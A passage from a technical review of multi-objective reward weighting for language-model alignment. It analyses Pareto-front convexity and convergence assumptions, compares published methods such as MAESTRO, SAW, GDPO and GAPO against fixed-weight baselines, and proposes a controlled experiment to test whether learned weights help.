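The developer sets the preference vector by hand, and the algorithm minimises the largest of the weighted losses instead of their sum. With the preferences of 0.96 and 0.01 used in the experiments, a low-preference loss has no influence until it is 96 times as large as the favoured one. This method can reach every part of the Pareto front, including the inward-curving parts that a weighted sum misses.

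The theorem guarantees that the method approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small permitted change improves every objective at once. With S objectives and T steps, the error scales as S/√T, so doubling the number of objectives takes four times as many steps for the same accuracy. The proof also assumes that the constraints and the active objectives have linearly independent gradients everywhere, which a network with redundant parameters would violate.

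The experiments weighted training data from HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In one test the inner learner trained a reward model, and in the other it fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama runs covered a hypervolume of 0.0247, about 1,500 times that of the better of two multi-objective baselines. This ratio exaggerates the difference because hypervolume multiplies the margins on all five objectives, so a margin 4.3 times as large on each would be enough to produce it.

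### Do language models meet the assumptions?

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so it has finitely many states and actions, but the size of the constants is a difficulty. In the PL condition that Zeng and colleagues use, the constant shrinks with the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least one token has a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less, so the square is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

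They also assume that training can start from any state and that the process keeps returning to each one. Language-model training starts from prompts, not partway through a response, and text generated token by token never returns to an earlier state. Treating each complete response as one action solves both problems, since only the prompts remain as states. But there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the smallest probability becomes far smaller.

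The KL penalty makes the best distribution over responses unique, which is the form of uniqueness the value penalty needs, but it does not make the network's parameters unique. The theory for inner problems with many solutions allows for redundant parameters, but it requires every local minimum of the inner loss to be global, which nobody can check for a large model.

The assumption of exact rewards is fairly easy to meet. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the inner learner receives its reward without noise, however poorly that reward reflects what people want. The outer score can be noisy as long as the noise averages out. A systematic error in the outer score, like that of Han's refusal scorer, is more serious, because the theorem then guarantees convergence towards weights that do well under the faulty scorer.

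The inner learner must also follow the gradient of the weighted reward. GRPO does not follow it exactly, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the difference in average rewards between two GRPO-trained policies is not the slope that the penalty method needs.

The proven rates describe runs much longer than most alignment training. The runs that Zhao and colleagues plot for MAESTRO last 200 policy steps. After that many steps, the factor k^(−1/3) in the regularised theorem has fallen to 0.17, and the factor k^(−1/10) in the unregularised theorem has fallen to 0.59. The constants that multiply these factors depend on the number of states and the smallest probabilities, and they could make either bound useless at 200 steps.

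## Do learned weights beat fixed ones?

A convergence theorem can show that an outer learner converges, but not that its weights are better than ones a developer could have fixed at the start. Papers on weights that change during training often give a theoretical reason to expect an advantage, but that reason is weaker for language models than it appears.

### Can fixed weights reach the whole Pareto front?

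Lu and colleagues start from the claim that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where it curves inwards. *One Model, Many Goals* makes the same objection to weighted sums. For example, suppose response C, the compromise in the three-response example, scores (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.6, 0.6). Neither A, at (1, 0), nor B, at (0, 1), beats C on both objectives. But no weights make C the best response, because its weighted reward is always 0.4 and the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5.

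This picture leaves out policies that mix responses. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives, so C isn't on the front at all. In general, if a policy follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its average score on every reward is

λ · (average under π₁) + (1 − λ) · (average under π₂)

Every point on the line between two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable too, so the set of achievable outcomes is convex and its front can't curve inwards. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, which Lu and colleagues also cite, each point on the front has some non-negative weights under which no other outcome scores higher. This still holds with a limit on the KL divergence, because a mixture's divergence is never more than the weighted average of its parts' divergences.

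One weight vector is enough for all prompts, because the average weighted reward is highest when the policy does as well as it can on each prompt. Prompt-specific weights therefore can't extend the front of average rewards, which Xu and colleagues plot for MEAL. Such weights could help if different prompts called for different balances between objectives, but those plots wouldn't show the benefit.

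A developer might still prefer C to a policy that gives dangerous instructions half the time. In that case, average rewards don't describe the developer's goal. Scoring each response by the lower of its two rewards would rank C first. Changing a weight shared by all responses would not, because A or B outranks C at every setting. Weights set for each response could rank C first by emphasising the response's worse reward, but MAESTRO's update encourages the reverse.

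The argument has a smaller gap when options tie. With the original C and no KL penalty, every mixture of B and C scores equally well at w = 0.4, so the weights alone don't determine which one training finds. A weak penalty selects one mixture but makes the result very sensitive to w. At β = 0.02, weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give average harmlessness of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60. A target of 0.70 needs w ≈ 0.42, which a grid with steps of 0.1 would miss. An outer learner could find this value, but the weight can stay fixed afterwards.

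### When the policy cannot mix

The convexity argument assumes that the policy can represent every mixture. A language model can come close by choosing its opening words at random. If it always picks the most likely token, it can't mix answers to a single prompt, but it can give one kind of answer to some prompts and another to similar ones.

Suppose a more restricted policy has one parameter a, between 0 and 1, and scores a² on one objective and (1 − a)² on the other. The balanced outcome, (0.25, 0.25) at a = 0.5, lies on an inward-curving front. With equal weights, the total score is lowest there, so training moves the policy to a = 0 or a = 1. Weights that rise sharply for whichever objective falls behind could hold the policy at the balanced point.

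The update rule in dynamic reward weighting does the opposite. At a = 0.6, the gradients are 1.2 and −0.8, which give influence scores of 0.48 and −0.32, so weight moves to the objective that is already ahead. The method's outer objective is the unweighted sum of the objectives' scores. Equal fixed weights already maximise that sum, so maximising it does not favour the parts of the front that fixed weights miss.

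Lu and colleagues also argue that the mapping from a policy's parameters to its scores is highly non-convex. That is true, but non-convexity can make the best policy hard to find whether the weights are fixed or changing.

Minimising the largest weighted loss, as *A Tale of Two Problems* does, can reach the inward-curving parts of the Pareto front. But *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* warns that optimising this kind of objective directly often makes training oscillate and stagnate.

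### Does it help to change the weights along the way?

If the inner problem has a single solution and training reaches it, the final policy depends only on the final weights. Earlier weights can still change how quickly training gets there.

For one idealised algorithm, a schedule has no advantage even in speed. Mirror ascent, also known in this setting as natural policy gradient, updates the log-probabilities directly. Let u be log(π/π_ref), ignoring constants. Each step of size η gives

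u_new = (1 − ηβ)u + η(w·r)

If training starts from the reference policy, u after any number of steps is a weighted sum of the past values of w·r. Training for the same number of steps with one fixed vector, an average of the past weights that favours recent ones, would therefore give exactly the same policy. For example, with β = 0.5 and η = 0.2, ten steps at w = 0.8 followed by ten at w = 0.2 produce the same policy as twenty steps at w ≈ 0.36.

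Real training differs from this in ways that could make a schedule useful. Ordinary policy gradients change likely responses faster than unlikely ones, a policy can't learn from responses it never samples, and large networks can retain effects of earlier objective weights. Most runs also stop before they converge. The case for changing the weights during training therefore depends on these effects, which only experiments can measure.

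### The precedent in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar debate about networks trained on several tasks at once. Many methods were meant to reduce conflict between tasks by adjusting the tasks' weights or gradients during training. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared five of these methods against fixed weights.

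In one experiment, Xin and colleagues trained a network to translate English into French and Chinese. In the fixed-weight runs, they varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent. They also tested five dynamic methods, which adjust the weights during training. Every method had the same batch size and number of steps, and its own learning-rate search. The dynamic methods' results all fell on the same trade-off curve as those of the fixed weights, and in most runs their weights barely changed. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The dynamic methods stayed near equal weights and did worse.

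Xin and colleagues also showed how easily a false improvement can appear. If researchers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last, the arbitrary choice of the first rate affects the best score six to seven times as much as the random seed does. Repeating runs with different seeds therefore does not make up for a baseline's poorly tuned learning rate.

Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at about the same speed and improved the whole trade-off curve.

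*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Simply adding the task losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat the complex methods. Kurin and colleagues suggest that those methods work partly as regularisation, whereas Xin and colleagues think they mostly pick different points on the same curve.

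These studies predate the systems in question, and most of the experiments used fixed datasets, whereas an alignment policy generates its own training data. They still support a reasonable standard, which is that a new method should beat the whole curve traced by well-tuned fixed weights, not just one point on it.

### Normalising each reward

GDPO normalises each reward separately and also normalises the totals across the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO, using equal fixed weights for both.

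| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tool calling | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tool calling | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | AIME mathematics | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME mathematics | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME mathematics | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this field. The settings came from an existing GRPO recipe, so if the tuning favoured either method, it favoured the baseline.

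On the mathematics problems, GRPO and GDPO both lost accuracy compared with the untrained model, because a second reward kept most answers under 4,000 tokens. For the 7B model, GRPO cut the share of answers over this limit from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent, and GDPO cut it to 0.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues then tried to favour accuracy by lowering the weight on the length reward. On AIME, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

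Changing the reward worked better. When the length reward counted only for correct answers, the 7B model trained with GDPO scored 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model, and 12.3 per cent of its answers were too long. An outer learner that could make only small changes to the original weights would have had almost no effect to learn from.

### Following the spread of each reward

*SAW* changes the weights during training but has no outer objective. It weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the current batch. A reward that is nearly the same for every response therefore gets less weight than one that still varies.

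This measure can also favour rewards the policy rarely earns. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. With one reward at each rate, the rarer one would get 91 per cent of the weight, even if the policy had no realistic chance of learning it. The measure also depends on each reward's zero point.

The SAW experiments independently tested Lu and colleagues' gradient-based weighting. Summarisation scores are out of 20, and tool-calling scores are percentages.

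| Task and model | Algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B | GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling, 3B | GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| Tool calling, 3B | GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

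SAW came first in all six comparisons, and the gradient-based method beat equal weights in five. However, switching from GRPO to GDPO with equal weights improved the summaries as much as adding SAW to GRPO did.

The differences in tool calling are small, and gaps of less than a point are weak evidence. With 3,331 test cases, each score has a sampling error of about 0.75 points. The reported scores average four evaluations, which doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ. With the 3B model, GDPO scored 0.7 points below GRPO here, but 1.7 points above it in Liu and colleagues' five-run comparison, which used an earlier version of the benchmark.

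The difference in training time is clearer. SAW added less than 3 per cent to the time per step, while the gradient-based method added 159 to 189 per cent. A developer could train with two different fixed weight vectors in less time than one gradient-based run takes.

### Balancing the gradients

Another family of methods chooses weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the original version, MGDA, a small enough step along the combined gradient improves every objective, unless that gradient is zero. But MGDA gives more weight to objectives with small gradients, including those the policy already does well on.

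In the earlier example, two objectives have gradients (3, 0) and (1, 1). MGDA puts all the weight on the second, because any contribution from the first would lengthen the combined gradient. Starting from equal weights, the rule of Lu and colleagues raised the first objective's weight to 0.67. GAPO, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, rescales the gradients before balancing them. If it makes them the same length, the weights on the original gradients are 0.32 and 0.68. All three methods are presented as improving the trade-off, but the rule of Lu and colleagues gives more weight to the first objective, while MGDA and GAPO give more to the second.

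Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one test set, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. The main comparison had no run with fixed weights on both rewards. The multiplier method from Safe RLHF, which was included, scored 5.02 and 1.83. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to the safety limit, so the multiplier soon stopped driving further gains in harmlessness.

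The P-GAPO variant, which rescales gradients to equal length before applying the user's weights, generally did better than ordinary fixed weights at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO never changes the user's weights, so its advantage at 0.4 and 0.6 comes from rescaling the gradients.

PAMA (He and Maghsudi, 2025) adapts the shortest-gradient rule to language models. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented it, it performed poorly, with similar results under all three reinforcement learning algorithms, which might mean the policy barely changed. One objective with a near-zero gradient would be enough to cause this, because the rule would give that objective nearly all the weight.

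### The published gains on common terms

The systems use different tasks and measures, so their gains aren't directly comparable. The table instead compares each system with the strongest fixed-weight baseline reported.

| System | Model | Fixed-weight baseline | Training runs | Scored by | Gain over that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAOPT | T5-base | Equal weights | Five | Training rewards and two experts | Better reflection, lower fluency |
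| Dynamic reward weighting | Qwen3-8B | Three hand-picked vectors | One reported | Training rules | None clear against ordinary settings |
| MEAL | Up to 4B | PPO, with some results omitted | Not stated | Reward models | Unclear from the curves |
| MAESTRO | 8B | Equal weights | One reported | Larger language models | 8.2 points on average with Qwen |
| SAW | Up to 3B | Equal weights | Not stated | Benchmark or training judge | 0.1 to 1.0 points in tool calling |
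| Constraint multipliers | GPT-2 | Best of ten trials | Five | Other measures of text quality | Better text quality |

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested constraint multipliers against the strongest baseline. Their task was also the clearest, because the target level for each reward was known. Equal weights, the most common baseline, are only one choice of fixed weights, and beating them could just mean that the task needed unequal ones.

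Tuning was probably unequal in at least one case. Lu and colleagues report tuning their gradient-based method over three learning rates, four schedules, three penalty strengths and two settings for each clipping limit. They then ran the fixed weights with the settings selected for that method. SAW is easier to compare fairly because all its tool-calling runs used existing settings.

Random weights are a useful control because they show whether varying the weights is enough to help. MAESTRO beat random weights by 5.5 points on average with Qwen, a smaller lead than it had over equal weights. In the MEAL ablation, random weights beat weights calculated from reward scores, even though that rule seems sensible.

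The choice of judge matters because policies can learn to exploit the reward models they are trained on. SAW used the same Gemini judge for training and for evaluating its summaries, and Li and colleagues evaluated P-GAPO with the reward models used to train it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports results from five seeds, and its method stayed ahead when evaluated with unseen reward models. However, its policy takes the weights as an input, so the experiments don't test whether one learned weight vector beats one fixed vector.

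Some of the best evidence for learning weights comes from weights that were learned and then held fixed. The data mixtures learned by HG-MS clearly beat equal weights when fresh models trained on them, as did the frozen weighting network in the MetaAPO experiments. Both results concern training data rather than rewards, but they suggest that finding good weights can matter more than changing them during a run.

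### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would separate the benefit of finding good weights from the effect of changing them during training. Researchers would choose the outer objective before training, apply the same KL limit to every method, and score the results with judges not used in training. All methods would use the same reward normalisation, and each would have its own learning-rate search.

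The search for fixed weights should get as much compute as tuning the outer learner. A gradient-based run took Lu and colleagues 24 hours on eight processors. If a fixed-weight run takes 14 hours, like their hypervolume variant, ten trial runs of the learned method use as much compute as 17 fixed-weight runs, enough to cover all 15 combinations of three weights in steps of 0.25.

The researchers would then run the learned method again with new seeds, alongside these controls:

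| Control | What it would mean if the learned weights did better |
|---|---|
| Best fixed weights from the equal-cost search | Learning has a practical advantage |
| Final learned weights, held fixed from the start | The earlier weights affected the result |
| Average learned weights, held fixed | Changing the weights helped, beyond their average balance |
| A recorded schedule, replayed with a new seed | Responding to the current policy helped |

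If runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each method needs about ten runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference. With the timings above, the whole experiment would take around 10,000 processor-hours. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 36 runs per method.

To test prompt-specific weights, researchers need one more control that shuffles the learned weights between prompts. This keeps the same set of weights but stops matching each prompt with the weights learned for it. Judges would also have to score each response against what its prompt required, because average rewards can't show whether the right prompts got the right weights.
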